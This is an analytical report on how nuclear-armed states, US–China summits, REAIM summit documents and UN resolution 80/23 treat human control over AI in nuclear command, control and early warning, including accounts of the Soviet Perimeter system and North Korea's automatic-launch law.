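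Some of the November text is useful for nuclear command, although it was not written for that purpose. Its measures apply to all "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks explain include decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under it, states should train the people who use these systems to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The February version did not mention automation bias. States should also test the systems rigorously, have senior officials oversee those with serious consequences, and be able to switch off any that do not behave as intended. All of these measures would apply to a missile-warning program. The 2022 pledge requires a person to be involved in assessing a warning, but it does not require states to train that person to question the computer's output.

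### The summits in Seoul and A Coruña

The nuclear sentence appeared again in September 2024, in the "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the series, and the first summit was in The Hague. Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* reports that 96 countries sent government representatives to Seoul. The Blueprint's fifth paragraph, as given in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, says it is "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, and then repeats the rest of the 2022 wording.

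The drafters added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This looks like an answer to the objection Depp describes, since it lets a government support human control without accepting that anyone should have nuclear weapons. If that was the aim, it seems to have worked, as Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu report more than 60 endorsements in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

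The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. Pakistan thereby accepted wording that three other nuclear-armed states had written. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the Blueprint, although it had endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit. Two months later, President Xi and President Biden agreed on a shorter sentence that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

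The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, the "Pathways to Action" from REAIM (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. The closest passage is a paragraph on decision-support systems, which "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Under that paragraph, the amount of human involvement depends on the situation and on factors such as training and fatigue. The endorsing states described the new text as building on the Blueprint they had agreed in Seoul, which they did not withdraw, and promised to make industry more aware of its principles.

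Support had fallen, with only 35 of the 85 countries present signing at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. More joined afterwards, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list. Harjani and Liu point out that this was the first of the three summit documents without support from either the United States or China, and they mention worsening relations between the United States and Europe, including over Greenland, as part of the background. The United States can't have been objecting to a nuclear pledge, because the text didn't contain one.

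The organisers of the summits had received a much stronger proposal from an independent Global Commission that the 2023 summit had set up. In September 2025, ten months before the participants in Rome asked for a treaty, the commission recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The states in A Coruña took note of the commission's report but did not repeat this recommendation.

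Harjani and Liu find the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states don't want anyone to impose conditions on their arsenals. This is a good explanation for why the states did not call for a treaty, but a less convincing one for why they dropped the nonbinding sentence from Seoul, which Britain, France and Pakistan had accepted 17 months earlier. The drafters may have wanted a practical document about testing, training and procurement, and left nuclear weapons to the UN, where the General Assembly had adopted resolution 80/23 two months before.

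### What American law requires

Congress has written part of the 2022 policy into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise "positive human actions". That wording protects the last part of the chain, where officers send the order and crews turn the keys, but not the "informing" part, so a warning system that assessed attacks by itself would not violate it.

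The law is also mild in form. Congress declared US policy using the word "should", but did not create an offence or cut off money. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, had introduced a stronger bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, with support from both parties. It would have barred spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban is easier to enforce than a statement of policy because officials who break it are misusing public funds. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill.

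An earlier law, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, directed the Pentagon to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, their command systems and the sensors that warn of attack. The Nuclear Posture Review repeats the commitment. The required review closely resembles the fail-safe review that the Rome Declaration calls on every nuclear state to conduct, although Congress didn't write the requirement with AI specifically in mind.

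### Whether the 2022 policy still stands

President Trump's administration was free to drop Biden's Nuclear Posture Review but has kept this part of it. In a national report for the NPT review conference in the spring of 2026, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the administration promised that the United States would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The United States drew attention to the report in its statement to the conference and held a side event about it, so the promise was deliberate.

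The 2022 promise applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, but the 2026 version leaves out those four words. This could broaden the promise, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical. It could also narrow the promise, because one officer at the end of an automated warning process might be enough if a human only has to be in the loop for "informing" as a whole. Most likely the drafters just wanted a shorter sentence, and the administration has not suggested that it meant to change the policy.

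The administration has been much less willing to make such promises together with other countries. It stayed out of the A Coruña document, and in December 2025 it joined Britain and France in voting against resolution 80/23. That month it also opposed two other UN resolutions, on autonomous weapons and on military AI, which both passed with more than 160 votes in favour. Bruun and colleagues note that the United States had voted for the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons. They attribute the reversal partly to the change of administration and partly to rising international tensions and objections to the text.

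More changes may be coming. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was preparing new guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Correll of Strategic Command said that the declared policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons would not change. Their reported remarks don't cover the human role in launch decisions. The Pentagon must send Congress a report before the guidance takes effect, but the association warns that the public may learn little from it. For now, the 2026 national report is the best evidence of current policy, and it keeps the core of the 2022 promise.

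### Why resolution 80/23 credits only Britain and France

The preamble to UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is slightly misleading about who made the pledge. It takes note of the promise on "informing and executing" but attributes it to France and Britain alone. The United States co-wrote the joint paper and used nearly the same words in its own strategy.

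The resolution doesn't explain the omission, and neither the Americans nor the drafters are known to have explained it publicly. American opposition to the resolution doesn't fully account for it, because France and Britain also voted against the resolution and still appear. The United States had not abandoned the policy, as its 2026 report shows, but that report came out about five months after the vote. In the autumn of 2025 the drafters may have been unsure whether the Trump administration stood by Biden's wording, or American diplomats may have asked them to leave it out.

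A simpler possibility is that the drafters wanted to mention each country once, as the resolution's preceding paragraph takes note of the 2024 statement by China and the United States. This would explain the text without any dispute behind the scenes and is probably the best guess, but it is only a guess. Unfortunately, a reader of the resolution would think that the United States had promised human control only over the decision itself, when it had also promised to keep people involved in the warning and the launch. At the 2026 NPT conference, the EU welcomed the commitment and correctly attributed it to France, the United States and Britain.

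## What did the United States and China agree in 2024?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific economies. They affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign a document, and the agreement consists of one sentence that appears in each government's own account of the meeting. The United States had already made stronger promises, but WUTC (2024), an American public radio station, reported that China had never made such a statement before.

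### Why it took two years

After the United States, Britain and France made their joint pledge in 2022, American officials pressed China and Russia to match it. In November 2023, before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California, a Hong Kong newspaper predicted that they would promise to keep AI out of nuclear warhead control. On AI, the two leaders agreed only that their governments would hold talks.

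Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised what it called Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions. They held no second round under Biden.

Chinese officials have said little in public about why they held back, but their wider policy suggests some reasons. China has long refused to negotiate over its nuclear forces while the United States and Russia have far more warheads. Secrecy also helps protect a smaller arsenal, because an enemy who doesn't know how it works can't be sure of destroying it, and a promise about command can prompt questions about how that command works. China held one round of arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, but suspended the talks in July 2024 in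 protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The wording may have been another obstacle. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, China declined to endorse the 2022 wording on "informing and executing", and the sentence Xi accepted two months later omits it. His government may have wanted to avoid limits on early warning, or just disliked signing a text its rivals had written.

The White House transcript *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) is the fullest American account of the negotiation, but it gives little detail. When a reporter brought up Seoul and asked whether China had changed its position, Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied that he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making. When pressed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." His answer suggests that American officials had wanted the agreement a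 year earlier. Donald Trump had since won the presidential election, which left Biden little time to seek further commitments from Xi.

### The American and Chinese accounts

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) reproduces the accounts both governments released on the day of the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's account included the nuclear sentence but left out two points about AI that appear in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A day later, the ministry's spokesperson published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both points.

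| Subject | White House, 16 November | Chinese readout, 16 November | Chinese spokesperson, 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" | The leaders "stressed the need" | The leaders "affirmed the need" |
| Risks of AI systems | Address them and improve AI safety | Absent | Deal with them and make AI safer |
| AI in the military field | Consider the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Consider the risks and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

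The difference between "affirmed" and "stressed" probably doesn't matter, particularly in a translation. By 17 November the two governments' passages on AI matched almost phrase for phrase, so their diplomats had most likely agreed on the text in advance and someone had shortened it for the first Chinese version. Most people still saw that shortened version, which left out Xi's acceptance of a need for caution about military AI in general.

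Chinese diplomats may have supplied the sentence on military AI. They had used very similar words in a 2021 position paper for UN talks on conventional weapons, which urged countries to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear sentence looks more like an American contribution. According to an analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, it was the one notable development, and the White House otherwise largely repeated its account of the Woodside meeting.

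### What the sentence covers

Both governments put the sentence on nuclear weapons in a passage about AI, but the sentence itself does not mention AI. Its wording would also rule out giving the decision to a machine that follows fixed rules. Biden and Xi spoke only about control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a military could let AI guide a missile or manage a communications network without breaking their promise. The headline of Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) suggests a wider ban on AI.

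The United States and China made no exception for retaliation, and for China this is probably the most important thing about the sentence. The Chinese government says it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, so its planners have to worry about a first strike that kills the leadership before anyone can give an order. A machine that fired back automatically would be one solution, but it would break the Lima promise.

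The sentence does not cover early warning, decision support or the steps in carrying out an order. The 2022 pledge requires human involvement at these stages, but China has never joined it.

Neither government defined "human control", so it is unclear who the human must be, how much time they need or what they must know. In the United States, the president decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, but outsiders do not know whether he could order a launch alone.

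Biden and Xi also agreed no way to check compliance and scheduled no further talks on the subject. Sullivan told reporters that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps". He thought that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps, and that the choice was up to China.

### How China describes human control

China's best-known nuclear promise dates from October 1964, when the government declared, on the day of its first nuclear test, that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. It also promises not to use them against countries that have none. China repeated the no-first-use policy in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, and it has proposed a treaty in which the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT would make the same promise to one another. The United States has declined, partly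 because its allies rely on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons first to defend them.

A state that kept to no first use would have fewer occasions for a launch decision, but it could still retaliate by mistake for an attack that had not happened. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe work on an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is another term for launch on warning. Some Chinese strategists consider it compatible with no first use because the other side would have fired first. That would be true only if the warning were correct, and the Lima sentence does not limit how machines produce the warning.

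In documents on military AI, Chinese officials use "human control" in a fairly undemanding sense. The 2021 position paper asks countries to keep weapon systems under human control and to make sure that people can suspend them at any time. In a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons, Chinese diplomats listed the features of the weapons that worried them, including that no human intervenes at any point while the weapon carries out its task and that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few militaries would want such a weapon, and any weapon that people could switch off would fall outside this description.

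An off switch is a useful safeguard for a slow-moving drone but a poor one for nuclear weapons, because no one can recall a ballistic missile. If Chinese officials took the Lima sentence to require only that a person be able to interrupt an automatic launch, that person would be *on* the loop, and the launch would go ahead if he did nothing. There's no evidence that they read it this way, and control over a decision naturally means that a person makes it. But the two governments never discussed a definition in public, so an American planner can't be certain how Chinese officials read the sentence.

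Xi also uses a broader phrase, that AI must always remain under human control. It has been part of Chinese policy since at least October 2023, when his government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of principles mostly about civilian technology. The phrase came up again in his meetings with Trump in 2026.

### The statement under Trump

In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement. "No, obviously not," he answered, adding that new administrations make their own decisions.

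Trump and Xi met once in 2025, at an air base in South Korea in October. They talked mainly about trade, and there is no sign that they discussed human control of nuclear weapons. Shortly before the meeting, Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. In December the UN General Assembly took note of the Lima statement in resolution 80/23. China abstained and the United States voted against the resolution.

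The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was a larger subject each time. In Beijing in May, they described their relationship as one of "strategic stability", a phrase the White House used in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Chinese government used the term more loosely than deterrence theorists do. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) explains that China had politics and economics in mind as much as weapons. Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on arms control. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, did not mention arms control in his statement on the visit.

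The Beijing summit revived official talks on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, which would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A commentary from China's Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), credited the summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

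When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up their work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Such a channel could help people deal with an accident, for example if an AI agent broke into a military network and the victim suspected an attack, but it would not by itself restrict what either military builds. The presidents were further apart on restrictions. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards "as Trump resists curbs". According to the Chinese account described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

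The United States and China came closest to renewing the Lima statement after their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. In the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he also says both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

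If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it covers much more than the Lima sentence, because major military operations include many conventional operations as well as nuclear strikes. But the human role he described is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. His first sentence even assumes that AI makes the decision.

The Chinese government has not confirmed his version. The state news agency Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this old, general phrase as Xi's proposal and mentions no agreement on military operations. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same sentence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep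 humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin of Russia, and the three issued a joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text does not repeat the Lima sentence or mention AI or human control, and it gives no date or agenda for the dialogue. A day later Trump said that China was building nuclear weapons at a "hot and heavy" pace, according to AP's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026).

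Neither government has withdrawn the Lima statement, but there is no sign that Trump and Xi have repeated it. The Trump administration told the 2026 NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop, which is consistent with the statement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami.

### Whether the promise cost anything

Neither government seems to have given up anything in Lima. The United States had already promised more in 2022. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. China's rulers have always kept the armed forces under tight Communist Party control, so they had little reason to let a machine start a war. Because neither side can inspect the other's command system, a government that wanted such a machine could probably build it in secret.

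Sullivan defended the agreement as a starting point. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. One agreed sentence gives diplomats something to build on, and it came only four months after China had walked away from arms control talks. On this argument, the statement's value depended on what followed, and very little followed in the next year and a half.

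There is a better argument for promises that require no immediate sacrifice. They are easier to obtain before anyone has a reason to refuse them. An automatic response could later become more tempting if missiles get faster or if China's leaders come to doubt that they would survive a first strike. A general who proposed one would now have to explain why China should break Xi's word, although Xi could overrule that objection and no court would stop him.

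Asking China to accept the 2022 wording on "informing" a decision would be a harder test, because it would extend the promise to China's growing early-warning network, where automation offers military advantages. China would have to give up some of those advantages, and it already turned the wording down in Seoul.

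## What have the other nuclear-armed states said?

India has told the UN that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons, and Pakistan supports the same principle. Russia objected to a General Assembly resolution on the subject but is not known to have rejected human control itself. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it would be difficult for it to make a promise about their use. North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically" if an attack endangered their command.

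These positions are hard to compare because governments rarely define their terms. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds limited clarity about what states think and what they mean by "human control" or "human in the loop".

### Russia

In May 2024 the United States invited Russia and China to promise human control over nuclear use. Only China is known to have done so. In June 2024 someone at a Moscow conference asked Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister in charge of arms control, whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. According to Reuters, he answered that recent work on nuclear deterrence would keep Russia secure "for decades to come". His answer was about keeping up with rivals and did not address who or what would decide to launch.

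Russia's published nuclear doctrine partly addresses whether a human must make the launch decision. The version that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which, read plainly, excludes a machine. But the same rule was in Russia's 2010 military doctrine, long before AI became a subject of nuclear diplomacy, so it isn't a response to the American request. The rule assigns authority within Russia and is not a commitment to other countries.

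RSIS reports that Russia voted against resolution 80/23, arguing that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Russia thereby refused to let the General Assembly set the terms, but it could still accept human control in a smaller forum. It has taken a similar position in UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons, where its diplomats argue that each state should choose its own form of human control.

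Russian specialists write more freely than officials. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* quotes work on a diagnostic model for the equipment of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. Such software could help engineers find faults without affecting any launch decision. In the comparison that the Observer Research Foundation reproduces, Russian sources also say that AI already supports decisions in daily military work. In PIR Center's *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, an analyst at a Moscow think tank argues that AI could strengthen nuclear command and make retaliation inevitable. The Soviet Union built a system for that same purpose 40 years ago. These specialists' views are not official policy.

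### How Perimeter works

Soviet engineers designed the secret Perimeter system in the 1970s because a sudden strike might kill the country's leaders before they could order a response. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The test looked unremarkable, but Blair (1993), a former US missile officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, explained that it was an exercise of Perimeter. The system went on duty in 1985.

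No government has published a technical description. Most of what outsiders know comes from retired Soviet officers and designers, often at second or third hand, and the details vary. The accounts agree roughly on this sequence:

1. Leaders who fear a nuclear attack switch the system on. The historian David Hoffman, whom Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* quotes, calls this the "permission sanction".
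2. Duty officers take their places in a hardened concrete globe deep underground. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, gives their number as three.
3. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, ground shocks, radiation and jumps in air pressure.
4. The officers find out whether they can still reach the military and political leadership. If they can't, they assume the leaders are dead.
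5. If the system is on, contact is lost and the sensors have registered a nuclear strike, the officers launch special command rockets.
6. The rockets broadcast launch orders as they fly over the country, and the surviving missiles take off even if their own crews are dead.

Machines therefore detect the explosions and fire the missiles, while people switch the system on and launch the command rockets. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could be launched "automatically" if the top commanders were killed. That fits the sequence if he meant the missiles rather than the command rockets. Hoffman found that Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version that needed no people.

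The officers may have little choice. According to *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion article in The Citizen, they "had to authorize" the launch once all three conditions were met. They could physically refuse, but their job was to check a list, and nobody would be left to tell them more. The leader who switched the system on would have made most of the decision before knowing whether an attack was coming.

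Perimeter may nevertheless have made a hasty launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* article in which Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, and Alexander Zheleznyakov say it was meant to restrain their own leaders. A leader who saw a warning of incoming missiles could switch on Perimeter and wait, since the country would still retaliate if the warning was true and nothing would happen if it was false. Yarynich had an interest in presenting his work as a safety device. But a secret weapon can't deter a foreign enemy, so the explanation fits the secrecy around the system.

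The system apparently still exists. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, said in 2011 that it was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the forces, later said it was working and "has even been improved". He didn't explain how, and there is no public evidence that the improvements include AI.

### India

India's Nuclear Command Authority has two councils. The Nautilus Institute's *Command and control of nuclear weapons in India* explains that the prime minister chairs the Political Council, which alone can authorise a nuclear strike. The national security adviser chairs the Executive Council, which gives advice and carries out orders. When the government announced this arrangement in 2003, it said it had also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, which would let others take over if India's leaders died.

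Anupam Ray, India's disarmament ambassador, acknowledged in the First Committee on 15 October 2025 that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and gave India's position that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans" (*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray, Permanent Representative of India*, 2025). Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri used the same words at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, on 24 February 2026. The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India’s commitment to responsible use* (2026), describes him as promising that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" will stay under human control. That is broader than what he said, because such decisions could include when to put forces on alert.

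India's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, like the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. But India made its promise alone, without asking China or Pakistan for anything in return.

In December 2025, between Ray's speech and Misri's, India abstained on resolution 80/23. Ballawar (2026) argues in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* that India shares the resolution's aim but wants rules that all states have helped to write and that apply equally to all. Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, adds that India's no-first-use policy depends on deliberate political authorisation, which heavy automation would undermine. This is a sensible reading, but it is Ballawar's interpretation and not a government statement.

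Indian officials have been more demanding about military AI in general. In June 2026 Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that human oversight should last "throughout the AI lifecycle", NDTV reports. Applied to nuclear command, this standard would cover the design and testing of a warning system as well as the decision to launch. Singh did not apply it to nuclear weapons, and it is unclear how India would. Researchers at SIPRI (2026) who compared AI in the nuclear systems of India, China and the United States relied partly on technical, media and industry reports because official policy was so unclear.

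India also agrees with the Rome participants about alert levels. In Geneva, Misri repeated India's call for "immediate and urgent steps" to take nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert. Analysts believe India keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, so it would give up less than Russia or the United States by taking such steps. That separation is becoming less common as India runs submarine patrols and stores missiles ready in sealed canisters.

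### Pakistan

Civilians formally lead Pakistan's National Command Authority, created in 2000. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include ministers and the heads of the armed forces. But its secretariat is a military organisation, and most outside analysts think the army has the decisive say. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army further. It made the army chief also chief of defence forces and created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, to which the prime minister appoints an army officer on the army chief's recommendation. A promise that humans will decide leaves open whether politicians or generals would do so, whereas Britain's promise of "human political control" specifies politicians.

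Pakistan has endorsed more demanding language on AI than India has. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan wrote that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It called this "a principle Pakistan supports" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This overstates those states' commitments, since neither the 2022 pledge nor the Lima statement includes the word "meaningful". Pakistan did not define the word, but elsewhere in the submission it warned that people may trust a machine's recommendations too much and that AI leaves less time for decisions.

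Pakistan also proposed three measures for the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate:

- a commitment to keep human control and not to replace human judgement in decisions on nuclear use
- a ban on using AI to manipulate data or to target nuclear command systems
- restraints on AI capabilities that could initiate pre-emptive strikes

The last two go beyond a state's own command system to cover what it might do to an enemy's. Pakistan has good reason to want this, because it worries that AI could help a stronger opponent find its weapons and make that opponent overconfident about destroying them in a first strike. But choosing the Conference on Disarmament lets Pakistan support a rule that is unlikely to bind anyone soon. The Conference works by consensus and has negotiated no treaty since the 1990s, and Pakistan itself has long blocked talks there on banning the production of fissile material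 for weapons.

Four days of drone and missile attacks between India and Pakistan in May 2025 made Pakistan's warnings more specific. That September the defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that autonomous munitions had been used in a conflict between the two countries for the first time, according to a United Nations summary. Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025) reports that he wanted a ban on military AI that lacks "meaningful human control".

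A month later Pakistan told the First Committee that one nuclear-armed state had used "high-speed dual-capable missiles", which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, against another. Its delegate asked how an AI-driven command system would react on detecting one. India does not accept that the missiles it fired had a nuclear role, but radar can't show which kind of warhead a missile is carrying. The danger also exists in peacetime. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan's officers, who had only minutes to work out what it was, did not retaliate.

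### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its leaders have said that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. Promising to keep human control over their use, or describing who gives the order, would imply that they exist. In November 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended a minister from cabinet meetings for calling a nuclear strike on Gaza an option.

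The policy still allows some statements. Israel could support a rule addressed to all states, or promise that humans would decide on the use of any weapon capable of mass killing, without saying which weapons it has. It could not easily publish a national policy on AI in nuclear command or report on a fail-safe review. While the policy lasts, Israel's silence is weak evidence about how much automation it uses or wants, because it would have to stay silent even if its safeguards were excellent. Israel voted against resolution 80/23.

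### North Korea

North Korea's law of 8 September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. If an attack endangers his command and control, the law provides that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

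The North Korean clause sets much looser conditions than Perimeter, the Soviet system, which required evidence of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The clause requires only that a hostile attack endanger the command system. A conventional missile aimed at Kim's bunker could be enough, even if he survived. The published clause does not specify who would judge whether the danger was real.

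"Automatically" more likely refers to a standing order to people than to a machine. Officers can carry out a plan decided in advance, and the law sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from decision to execution. Analysts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* discussed the possibility that Kim would delegate launch authority to lower commanders. A machine would need sensors that could reliably recognise an attack on the leadership, and North Korea has never shown that it has them. It has announced drills of a nuclear management system called "Nuclear Trigger", but it has not said that the system can fire by itself.

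North Korea's constitution, revised in March 2026, supports this reading. Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, and lets him delegate authority to use them to the "state nuclear command organization". South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea put it online in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026) confirms that the official version includes the delegation clause.

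*North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation. The American research group thinks Kim may be responding to South Korean plans to strike his headquarters, and to the risk that scattered mobile launchers would lose contact with him. *Quick Take* (2026), from the specialist North Korea website 38 North, argues that the article probably just publicises an existing arrangement from the 2022 law. Both can be right, because the explicit wording is new but a strike without Kim's order always required someone or something else to start it.

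In May 2026 several news outlets reported that North Korea had just adopted a policy of automatic nuclear attack if Kim is assassinated. Fox News quoted an "updated provision", but its wording is almost identical to the 2022 clause, so the reports probably presented an old rule as new. eKantipur's *North Korea threatens nuclear attack if Kim is killed* (2026) quotes Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, who thinks such a policy could have existed earlier. He links its new prominence to the killing of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, in an American and Israeli attack that February.

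Neither the 2022 clause nor Article 89 mentions AI, although Kim told the ruling party's congress in February 2026 to develop the technology for defence. If "automatically" means a standing order, a human would still launch the weapons, though it might be an officer who had lost contact with the capital and had orders to fire immediately. North Korea could then claim to meet the narrowest version of human control.

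## What have UN resolutions and treaty conferences asked for?

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Assembly demanded that people keep control of these systems and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nuclear-armed states voted in favour, although several had already promised much of what the resolution asks for (RSIS, 2026).

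Mexico drafted the resolution and began consulting other governments in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored it from the start, and the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) lists ten later co-sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. Mexico and the five original co-sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which the nuclear-armed states reject. They left the treaty out of the text, so a government could vote for the resolution without supporting the ban.

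The final version was milder than some supporters wanted. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that the sponsors had given up "a considerable portion" of their ambition in order to win wider agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still had not supported the text.

### The dangers named in the preamble

The Assembly begins the preamble by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, and adds that measures to reduce nuclear risks are no substitute. Two paragraphs then describe what could go wrong with AI.

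In the fifth paragraph, the Assembly worries that AI could reduce human control and lead to "induced distortions in decision-making environments and shortened action and response windows". That is, software could give leaders a false picture of events and less time to notice that it is false. The Assembly considers this most dangerous in decisions about whether to launch, where it could lead to "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use". The resolution doesn't define these three terms, but they usually refer to different failures. Use would be accidental if a technical fault set off a weapon. It would be unintended if a president ordered a strike in response to an attack that never happened, since he would not have ordered it had he known the facts. It would be unauthorized if an intruder or a rogue officer sent the order.

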